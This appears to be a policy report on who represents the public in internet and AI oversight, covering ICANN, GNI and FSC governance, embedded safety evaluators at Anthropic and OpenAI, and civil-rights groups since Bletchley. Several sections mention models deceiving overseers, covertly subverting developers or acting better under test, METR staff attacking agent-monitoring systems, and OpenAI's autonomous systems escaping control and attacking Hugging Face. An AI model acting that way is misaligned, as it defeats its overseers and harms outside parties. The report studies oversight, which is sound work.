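ICANN did not hold another such election. In 2002 its president, Stuart Lynn, argued that global online elections were unworkable, and the board dropped them in a wider reorganisation. Such doubts were reasonable, because the voters were a tiny, self-selected fraction of internet users, ICANN had only weak checks on their identity, and a company or government able to enrol a few thousand people could have won a region's seat. Supporters of the elections suspected, perhaps rightly, that the board also disliked the directors voters had chosen.

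A nominating committee took over much of the task. It chose eight voting directors under the 2006 bylaws, excerpted in ICANN's *Nominating Committee*, and still nominates eight of the sixteen. BTW Media's *Sixteen voting directors and the scale of global claims* describes how the other eight seats are filled. The organisations for internet addresses, country-code domains such as .uk, and generic domains such as .com nominate two directors each. ICANN's president holds a seat automatically, and the At-Large Community, a network of groups for ordinary internet users, nominates the last director.

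Users once had five ICANN directors chosen by ballot. These were replaced by a single director chosen through organised user groups, but users waited years for that seat, which ICANNWiki dates to October 2010. The At-Large Community made its latest choice in February 2026, announced in ICANN's *At-Large Board Member Selection*, and sent it for formal appointment to the Empowered Community, which is made up of groups from across ICANN and can also remove directors.

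The nominating committee picks eight directors, one short of a majority on a full board, so how it works matters a good deal. ICANN's *The Nominating Committee Structure* describes fifteen voting delegates who serve one-year terms, with at most two in a row, and who "are not accountable". This frees them from taking orders from the groups that sent them, which probably helps them find competent directors whom no single industry controls. But users who dislike those directors cannot vote against them or the delegates who picked them. The committee also fills some seats on the At-Large Advisory Committee, which is supposed to speak for users.

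### Companies and their critics at the GNI

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has no government members, and the companies it monitors sit on its board. Its *Governance Charter*, last revised in April 2024, gives companies up to six seats, nongovernmental organisations three, academics two and investors one. An independent chair brings the maximum to thirteen. Each group picks its own directors after consulting the others, so the companies cannot choose who represents the other groups.

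The six companies cannot win a vote by themselves. Major decisions, such as expelling a member, placing a company under special review or changing how assessors examine companies, require two thirds of the full GNI board and at least half of each group. With all thirteen seats filled, that means nine votes, including at least three from companies, two from nongovernmental organisations, one from an academic and one from the investor. Four companies can therefore block a special review of a fifth. The investor can block one alone because it holds its group's only seat. Two of the three directors from nongovernmental organisations can also block one.

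Money also gives the companies influence. They supply funding for the GNI, while the other groups pay nominal dues. Each company negotiates the fee with its assessor, although the GNI accredits assessors and its board can reject one whose independence is in doubt. Members of the public can complain about a company, but the GNI has not yet set up a complaints procedure, so for now it forwards complaints to the company concerned.

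### Where the boundaries fall

Anyone designing a seat for the public in AI oversight would have to choose between fixed categories and open entry. Fixed categories, as at the ILO, prevent a rich industry from taking most of the seats, but they preserve the divisions that seemed important to the founders. (FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers, reserves board seats for firms of different sizes.) Open entry lets new groups in, but under a simple headcount it gives the most power to whoever can recruit the most members. The FSC combines open entry with fixed weights for each group, which shifts the dispute to how the groups are defined.

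A hypothetical AI oversight assembly has 100 members: 60 companies, 25 catastrophic-risk organisations and 15 civil-rights groups. A proposal to require developers to test their models for bias in hiring gets 45 votes: 20 from companies, 10 from catastrophic-risk organisations and 15 from civil-rights groups.

| How the assembly counts votes | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One member, one vote; simple majority | 45% | Fails |
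| Two equal blocs, companies and public-interest groups; simple majority | 48% | Fails |
| Three equal blocs, one for each kind of member; simple majority | 58% | Passes |
| Three equal blocs under the FSC's majorities | 58%, with only one bloc above half | Fails |

Each group votes the same way in every row. The proposal fails when the catastrophic-risk and civil-rights groups share one "civil society" bloc, because the larger group outvotes the smaller one within it. It passes when they have separate blocs, unless each bloc also has a veto. Whoever defines the blocs can therefore shape the result before the first meeting, and a company that could not buy the civil-rights groups' support might settle for having them merged with another group.

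Equal blocs are also risky if one has few members. If the civil-rights bloc had only two members, they would have as much weight as sixty companies, and a company could gain a third of the votes by winning over very few people. The contestability that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted would help, since new groups could join the bloc and outvote the two. The FSC lets new groups join in this way, though the ILO largely does not.

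Choosing representatives involves a similar trade-off. A group that chooses its own directors, as at the GNI, can send someone the companies dislike, but it may also keep sending the same well-connected people. This is perhaps why the GNI now limits how long an institution can stay on the board. An independent committee that appoints directors, as at ICANN, can more easily balance skills and regions, but its appointees have a weaker link to the people they are supposed to represent.

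A vote is also of little use to a group that cannot afford to take part. The FSC sets different membership fees for the north and the south, and it helps with the cost of attending its assembly as far as its funds allow, giving southern members priority. Members can also vote online or give their vote to another member, who may carry the votes of at most five organisations. But under the rules for the 2025 assembly (FSC, 2025), anyone who wanted to amend a motion during the week needed signatures from ten members of each chamber who were physically in Panama, so a small forest community in the south that voted on the final text from home could not sign a request to change it.

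### Leaving, and what a member can do instead

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, belonged to the GNI from the initiative's founding in 2008 until October 2013, when it resigned after leaks about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The companies could not discuss secret orders they had received from the US government, even in the GNI's confidential meetings. In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) said it could no longer sign joint statements about the security of products when it might be missing the most important facts. It also doubted that any audit, however independent, would reveal what governments had secretly compelled a company to do.

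More seats would not have helped EFF, because even with half the board it could still have been unaware of an order that the companies were legally forbidden to mention. Staying also had a drawback, since the public would take EFF's name on a statement to mean that somebody independent had checked. EFF preferred to work with companies directly and publish under its own name, though it supported groups that chose to remain.

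In February 2016 a second member left for different reasons. Labowitz and Posner (2016) told the GNI in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* that it lacked the staff, governance structures and "shared vision" to do its job. They wanted a credible and transparent way of judging whether companies respected human rights. They also thought it premature to agree terms for admitting a group of telecommunications companies before fixing these problems, and they saw too little interest on the board in fixing them.

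The digital-rights organisation Access Now resigned in October 2020 from the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded in 2016 to discuss responsible AI with outside groups. Access Now had joined about a year earlier. In its resignation letter, it thanked the Partnership for the chance to meet others in the field but complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*, nonprofit, civic and rights groups made up more than half of the Partnership's membership of over a hundred. That majority gave them little influence because the member companies were free to ignore the Partnership's recommendations.

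EFF lacked information, and Access Now lacked influence over the companies. Each resignation brought a day or two of publicity and left the companies with one fewer critic inside the organization. A group does better if it has an option between staying silent and resigning.

The FSC offers more of these intermediate steps than the GNI. Members with 5 per cent of the voting power can call an assembly, and any member backed by two others can start proceedings to expel another. Groups can also file complaints against companies. The conservation organisation WWF filed one against the Austrian timber company Schweighofer without leaving the FSC, and the FSC cut its ties with the company in February 2017, according to a notice cited by Earthsight. A GNI member can raise concerns about an assessor and vote through its group's directors, but it risks expulsion if it publishes what it learns in confidential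 discussions.

### Whether the seats changed decisions

Voting rules show who can block a decision, but a group may hold a veto for years without affecting anything. Judging whether its seat mattered requires knowing what the body would have done without it, which the evidence for these four bodies mostly doesn't show.

The FSC comes closest. Its members voted on 36 motions in Panama, and the FSC's summary of the week lists 16 that passed, including measures to make certification easier for Indigenous peoples and to develop markets for small forest owners in tropical countries. The board cannot alter an approved motion, so members do more than give advice. But the list doesn't show whether southern or social members were decisive, and other motions that passed, such as one to simplify the FSC's rules, would have suited many companies.

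Groups at the ILO have shown their power most visibly by withholding agreement. In 2012 the employers disputed whether an ILO convention protected the right to strike. The conference committee that examines countries' breaches of labour standards could not agree on which cases to hear, so it heard none that year. La Hovary (2015), in *A Challenging Ménage à Trois?*, treats the dispute as a sign that the balance of power between employers and workers had changed. The employers' seats plainly affected the outcome, but it is less clear that the public gained, since workers in the countries due for examination lost a hearing.

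As it was leaving the GNI, EFF credited "initiatives like the GNI" with making internet companies more aware of censorship and surveillance, and noted that many large companies now published reports on government demands. This is some evidence of the GNI's influence, since EFF was a critic with no reason to flatter it. But companies also had customers to reassure after the surveillance leaks, and EFF did not compare GNI members with companies that had not joined.

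The Partnership on AI's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied to Access Now that the Partnership worked closely with technology companies to change their behaviour. Outsiders had little way to check this claim. VentureBeat noted that the Partnership named its members but rarely disclosed which of them had contributed to a given policy paper.

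## Safety evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Catastrophic-risk organisations have more inside access to frontier developers than any other public-interest party. Since October 2026, six people from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, have worked at Anthropic with much of the access of an employee. In November OpenAI agreed to let in staff from METR and three other organisations. People in the field call these staff embedded evaluators. They cannot vote on a developer's decisions or stop a release, so their influence depends on what they see and what they are free to publish.

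### From testing finished models to working inside

Outside evaluators began by testing models shortly before release. OpenAI says it first used them for GPT-4, in 2023. For GPT-5, it had them test whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments or hack. Developers' safety frameworks cover the same dangers, which few people outside the companies knew how to test for. METR, one of the exceptions, started as a team at the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023, according to its *Updates*. It has since tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

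The evaluators came to think that testing a finished model was not enough. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, gives the reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The danger may lie as much in the company's monitoring and procedures as in the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and argues that the problem arose too early in development for a test of the finished model to have caught it.

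METR had tried deeper access before the companies promised it. For a month from mid-February 2026, it assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted in the text, no company withheld anything important to the report's conclusions.

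In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge. Amodei wanted the evaluators to check whether a developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. Both companies had also promised the White House they would work with outside auditors or evaluators. No legislature or other public body created these positions or chose the evaluators.

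### METR at Anthropic

*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. They can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information, but METR can tell readers when information has been redacted and whether it mattered.

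Anthropic also sets the qualifications for its evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise in testing frontier models and for independence, which rules out holding shares in the company. According to Signal and Syntax (2026), a change in April 2026 allows Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewer. The trust is an independent part of Anthropic's governance, so managers have somewhat less control over who reviews their work, but the choice stays within the company's own structure.

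In an assessment published on 5 November, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. METR was free to publish these findings even though they are uncomfortable for a company that has called for AI development to slow down.

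However, readers cannot check how METR reached its conclusion. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. When the evidence is ambiguous, readers who see only the conclusion have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

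Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the report on 27 November. A week later White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing. METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic picked, has therefore seen evidence about the pace of AI development that a committee of elected politicians has not.

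Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank, but those supervisors are more independent. They work for the state, and the bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their findings. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR is too small for the job. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, but the point about authority still holds because no law requires the company to keep METR on site.

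### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI split its programme among four organisations, each with its own subject.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
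| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they are trained | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member who takes part and decides whether they may see more than the agreed material. OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and desks, but Transluce takes no fee. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though one reason for working inside OpenAI was to study such models before release.

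The full text of Transluce's report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee, after trying its contact at the company and then OpenAI's executives. This lets it appeal past the managers it is assessing, but only to a committee of the same organisation.

Apollo Research has a different problem with publication. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to its terms as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If Apollo has no logs to check and OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can report only that OpenAI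 declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

If a staff member whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer with bad news would know this and might well keep quiet. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

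Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, concludes that the pilots break Altman's pledge, though they may satisfy the looser promise OpenAI made to the White House. Judging by the published terms, he seems right. The pilots could still move closer to the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

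### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators and researchers had tried to set terms before the companies did. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September with more than a hundred signatories, set out what the developers would need to do for the scheme to be credible. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, a network of outside evaluators, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce is now one of the organisations inside OpenAI, and it therefore helped write the standard for judging its own terms. The conditions come from people who want the seats, which isn't sinister, since few others know the work well enough to write them.

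**Independence.** The signatories wanted evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with the company they evaluate, and whose pay and rewards don't depend on what they find. Transluce's unpaid pilot fits these conditions well, but Goodfire is a harder case. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. Refusing that much money is a sign of independence, but a firm that may get another offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the bidder. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which also makes its work look more like consulting than oversight. Anthropic is using the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR. Large consultancies earn fees by helping clients adopt AI systems, so the condition about other business is relevant to Accenture too.

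The Forum's signatories wanted several evaluators with different expertise, who could explain where their conclusions differ. OpenAI has four evaluators, and Anthropic has METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Comparing conclusions is difficult when each evaluator has its own subject. Apollo and METR will both look at how training affects a model's behaviour, so they may be able to check each other there, but nobody else is due to review the internal tests that Transluce is reviewing. If a developer captures the only evaluator working on a subject, no other evaluator is there to check its findings.

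**Openness about methods, findings and terms.** The evaluators have been open about the terms of their work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo Research's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement, and METR and Transluce have similar rights. The evaluators have been less open about findings because of Anthropic's redactions and OpenAI's ban on publishing about internal models, so readers can learn exactly how much is missing but not what was left out.

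DoNews' *AI评估机构论坛发布第三方风险评估最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the letter, also lists the demands for employee-level access, a line to the board and protection from retaliation. Anthropic describes METR's access as employee-like, while OpenAI's pilots fall well short of that. Transluce has a line to the board's safety committee. Protection from retaliation is the hardest to secure, because a company that dislikes an evaluator can let a six-week agreement run out rather than sue or sack it.

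Partly for this reason, other researchers wanted longer commitments. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days after the open letter, recommended continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. Under the published terms, Transluce's pilot ends in mid-January and Apollo's in the spring.

### Money, friendships and the next invitation

Contracts can forbid evaluators from holding shares or accepting fees, but they are less able to control who donates to an evaluator, who its friends are and where its staff hope to work next.

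Much of the money for research on catastrophic AI risk has come from a few donors, some of whom also invested in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic and the main funder of Open Philanthropy. In 2022 that foundation recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. One of the foundation's chief executives at the time was married to a co-founder of Anthropic. METR has since become independent and found other funders, including the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. A large budget makes it easier to turn down any one donor, unless most of the money comes from people with the same interests.

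None of this shows that a donor has ever softened a report, but shared funding would weaken the evaluators as separate checks. Donors' holdings matter too. Bak-Coleman (2026) complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the Forum's earlier independence standard, AEF-1, lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the point with a story. A brother and sister found an AI company and ask their father to invest. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from his father's charity. While he is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He worries that if his report is harsh, he will lose both the job and the next invitation to evaluate. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting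 or pending job offers, and its rules are lenient about family and friends. The example is deliberately extreme, but most of its circumstances are common in a small profession. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the rules for the company's pilots do provide for disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods.

METR has disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges replies that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison is fair as a statement of the standard, but accountancy is a huge profession, so someone else can usually take over. If METR withdrew everyone with friends at Anthropic, it might have few people left who could do the work.

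Friendship can also influence a report unintentionally. People who share an office and have read the same books tend to agree on which dangers are serious and which arguments are respectable. An evaluator from the same circle may test strictly whether a model could evade its monitors but never ask whether the company should have trained it. The 1993 critic of Ayres and Braithwaite had this sort of influence in mind, which a ban on owning shares does not address.

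### What the evaluators have been willing to say

The best evidence that METR is willing to criticize the companies that give it access is what it has published about them. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how the model was being used. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

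METR has also found weaknesses in both companies' security. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new weaknesses. In October it reported similar results from a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research. These exercises are good evidence of METR's competence, since the companies' own experts had missed the weaknesses or at least not fixed them. They also fit the cooperative role that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for outside groups.

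But each of these criticisms helps the company get better at what it already intends to do. Publicly attacking the company's whole course is riskier for an evaluator. In November 2026, such an attack came from another part of the safety movement, in the "MisAnthropic" statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than a thousand signatures within a week.

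On 20 November, *Transformer Weekly* quoted Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that other safety groups agreed in private but feared for their relationships or their funding. If he is right, the people with the best view of Anthropic have a reason not to tell the public everything they think, which would be a serious charge against anyone holding a seat on the public's behalf.

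It is hard to know how much weight to give this claim. Unnamed groups can't confirm or deny what they think in private, and Hendrycks had a statement to promote. He has also advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. An organisation might also have an innocent reason for refusing to sign, even if it had no donors to worry about. An auditor who signs a petition against a client will find it hard to persuade anyone that the next audit is impartial. But outsiders can't tell whether an organisation is silent out of principle or fear. Evaluators could make this easier to judge by publishing a rule, before the next controversy, about when they will comment on a company's strategy.

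### Whom the evaluators speak for

METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire do best on competence, but even there the field is young. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because nobody has settled on methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Unlike a financial auditor, who can compare the accounts with agreed rules, an embedded evaluator often has to decide what the rule should have been. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that others can argue about it and standards can develop. Anthropic's redactions make this much harder.

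The public did not elect or authorise any of these organisations, and the developers chose which evaluators to let in. Ayres and Braithwaite would have refused METR formal powers for that reason. Contestability works only if someone other than the overseen firm chooses the evaluators, so it does little to protect the public here. A rival evaluator can apply for a place at Anthropic or OpenAI, but the company decides whether to let it in, which gives competing evaluators a reason to please the company.

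Opinion polls can make up for part of this. If 70 per cent of people told a pollster that independent experts should test powerful AI models before release, that would be good evidence that the public wants the testing done. It would not show who the public thinks should do it, and support might fall if the question added that the developer chooses the experts and can black out their evidence. Support for a pause in AI development would give the evaluators even less of a mandate, because their agreements don't let them impose a pause. Even when a poll shows support for a policy, the respondents cannot later dismiss METR.

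The evaluators do answer to the public in looser ways. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 about the Hugging Face incident, and Apollo's chief executive has also testified there. Journalists and rival researchers read the evaluators' reports closely, and an evaluator that missed a disaster would lose its reputation. That risk puts pressure on organisations that depend on trust, but the pressure works slowly and comes mostly from people who already follow the subject.

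These seats fall short of representing the public mainly because their remit is narrow. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers only the danger of people losing control of AI through models that covertly subvert their developers. GovAI's researchers in effect chose three places to start: the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of models. The OpenAI pilots cover the same areas, and SecureBio adds biological risks at Anthropic. These priorities are reasonable for preventing a catastrophe, but they leave out privacy, discrimination and lost jobs. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also omits the last two.

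This gap would remain even if evaluators were better informed, because the developer agrees the scope of their work before they start. Transluce, for example, studies child safety as part of its ordinary work, but OpenAI has engaged it to review tests for deception and similar behaviour. If its staff found evidence that a model was harming children, they could ask OpenAI for permission to investigate further, but OpenAI could refuse.

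## Civil-rights and AI ethics groups since the Bletchley Park summit

Civil-rights and AI ethics groups work on much of what the embedded evaluators' agreements leave out, such as discrimination and surveillance. None of the organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in autumn 2026 is a civil-rights group. Complaints about these groups' absence date back to at least November 2023, when the British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

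### The Bletchley guest list and two protests

UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, one of the summit's organisers, planned for about 100 people, split roughly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. The final guest list, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names organisations rather than people: 46 academic and civil-society bodies, 40 from industry, 27 governments besides the British one, and seven multilateral organisations. Academia and civil society therefore made up 38 per cent of the organisations listed, slightly more than industry.

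That figure overstates civil society's share. More than half of the 46 are universities, academies and research institutes. The category also includes the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which African governments created by treaty, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of an AI company. By a rough count, six worked mainly on catastrophic risk, including the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. About six others worked mainly on rights and present harms, including the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). Each group had about 5 per cent of the places. The list includes no trade unions or consumer groups.

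The government did hear from other groups beforehand, but only through consultation. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) mentions a roundtable that the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, held with civil-society organisations.

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent the prime minister an open letter. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and the campaign Connected by Data coordinated it, and the signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty and the main international union confederations. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports the signatories' complaint that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". They wanted those communities to have an equal seat at the summit and in the work that followed. Two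 signatories, AI Now and Mozilla, did have places at the summit.

Seven organisations and five individuals who attended the summit made a second protest by signing CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which dealt more with the powers overseers should have than with who should get a seat. They asked governments to enforce the laws that already applied to AI and to require independent testing at every stage of a system's development and use. They also wanted legal liability for harm and regulators able to impose sanctions. According to the full text published by the AI Now Institute, regulators and researchers should set the terms on which evaluators get access, but three years later Anthropic and OpenAI largely set those terms themselves.

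The signatories of the second statement admitted that they were "a limited few" who could not speak for everyone affected. One of them, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, works on extreme risks, so the two camps already overlapped somewhat in 2023.

### Present harms and possible catastrophes

Earlier that year, the catastrophic-risk side had made its case in the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The reasoning is that some harms are too large to undo. A regulator can compensate people whom an algorithm wrongly refused a loan, but it can't compensate people killed by an engineered pandemic, so it has to act before anyone is harmed.

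The letter to the prime minister began with people who had already been harmed: workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers profiled by postcode, and people under biometric surveillance. It described the summit's subject as "speculation" about remote risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. Access Now was blunter in its commentary on the *UN Global Digital Compact*, complaining that "science fiction risks that will never materialize" were draining regulators' energy while real violations went ignored.

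Part of the disagreement is about evidence. A rejected borrower can bring the bank's records to court, where the bank can dispute them, but a forecast of catastrophe can't be tested in the same way. That standard of proof could be met only after the catastrophe had happened. Catastrophic risks have also become harder to call "remote". In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems slipped out of the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, though the incident fell far short of a catastrophe.

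The two sides also disagreed about whose losses count as grave. AI Now's executive director, Amba Kak, told the ministers and company heads at Bletchley that she was one of "woefully few" civil-society voices in the room. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) cites Kamala Harris, then US vice president, for the view that losing healthcare coverage, or going to prison because of a facial-recognition error, is existential for the person it happens to. That is true, and it explains why the word "existential" annoyed many campaigners, but it doesn't make the loss or ruin of one life as large a loss as a catastrophe that could kill everyone.

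Some critics also suspected the companies' motives. In Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said it "set off red flags" that so many companies were willing to sign up to regulation based on risk. She wanted regulators to start from people's rights instead. A regulator that weighs risks may tolerate a small harm to a few people if the benefits are large, whereas a right gives each of those people a claim however large the benefits are. Her suspicion is harder to assess, because companies do prefer rules about a distant danger to rules that cost them money this year, but they may also agree to a rule because it is sensible. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, critics would need evidence that the industry deliberately moved policy away from the public interest.

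### What these groups know, and whom they represent

Much of what the public knows about biased AI comes from civil-rights and AI ethics groups. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified a person's gender from a photograph. None misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. The companies had not published any such comparison. This kind of audit depends more on carefully chosen photographs and a sensible question than on privileged access.

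Litigation can force the disclosure of facts that an audit cannot obtain. Liberty, which had no formal oversight role, represented Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, in a case against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that this use was unlawful, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software it had bought was biased.

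The groups differ in whom they can claim to represent. The TUC brings together 48 unions with 5.5 million members, who can vote their leaders out. That gives it a strong mandate on work, though few members chose their leaders for their views on facial recognition. Amnesty and Liberty also have members, but people join them to defend rights in general, and most people harmed by algorithms belong to neither. AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute are research institutes that, like METR, have no members to elect their leaders.

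Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said that the organisations behind the 2023 letter "represent the interests of millions", which is a more careful claim than saying they represent millions of people. A researcher can correctly identify what migrants at a border need even if no migrant appointed her, but if she gets it wrong, the migrants cannot replace her.

These groups also depend on their funders. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute, and many American research institutes also rely on foundation grants. A foundation has less reason than an AI company to want a gentle report, but it can change its priorities and leave a group unable to pay its staff. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025) say in *Civil Society* that such groups need sustainable resources to act as a counterweight to companies and states. Groups that rely on the same foundations are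 also less independent of one another.

These groups are good at assessing products already in use but much weaker at assessing what happens inside a laboratory. They can buy access to a released model like any other customer, but they can't examine a model before release, read the developer's internal tests or see which complaints the company has received.

### From a "missed opportunity" to a moratorium

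The declaration governments signed at Bletchley mentioned human rights as well as catastrophe. The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* took this as a hopeful sign that governments had recognised that framing AI risk as existential was too narrow.

The Paris summit of February 2025 disappointed both camps. Leaders had largely stopped mentioning extinction in their speeches, but they did not discuss discrimination instead. Article 19, which had signed the 2023 letter against the focus on existential risk, complained in *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* that there was little discussion of risk of any kind and that leaders praised AI in terms that suited the industry. If talk of extinction had been the main thing keeping rights off the agenda, rights should have received more attention in Paris. But one summit can't settle whether it was, because governments had also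 become keener to attract investment.

By 2026, some groups from the two camps had begun to sign the same texts. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, carries the logos of the American Federation of Teachers, several religious organisations, the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful models. In September, the heads of the leading AI companies talked of slowing down. Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) accepted their warning but not their advice. The digital-rights group wanted Congress to hold the companies accountable for harm already done and to prevent future harm, without entrenching the biggest firms or damaging open-source models.

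On 29 September a coalition of more than 60 civil society organisations and experts went further and called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Its members included Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom organisation, and other members of IFEX, an international network of free-expression groups. The signatories said their work ranged from digital and workers' rights to education, the environment, and racial and gender equality.

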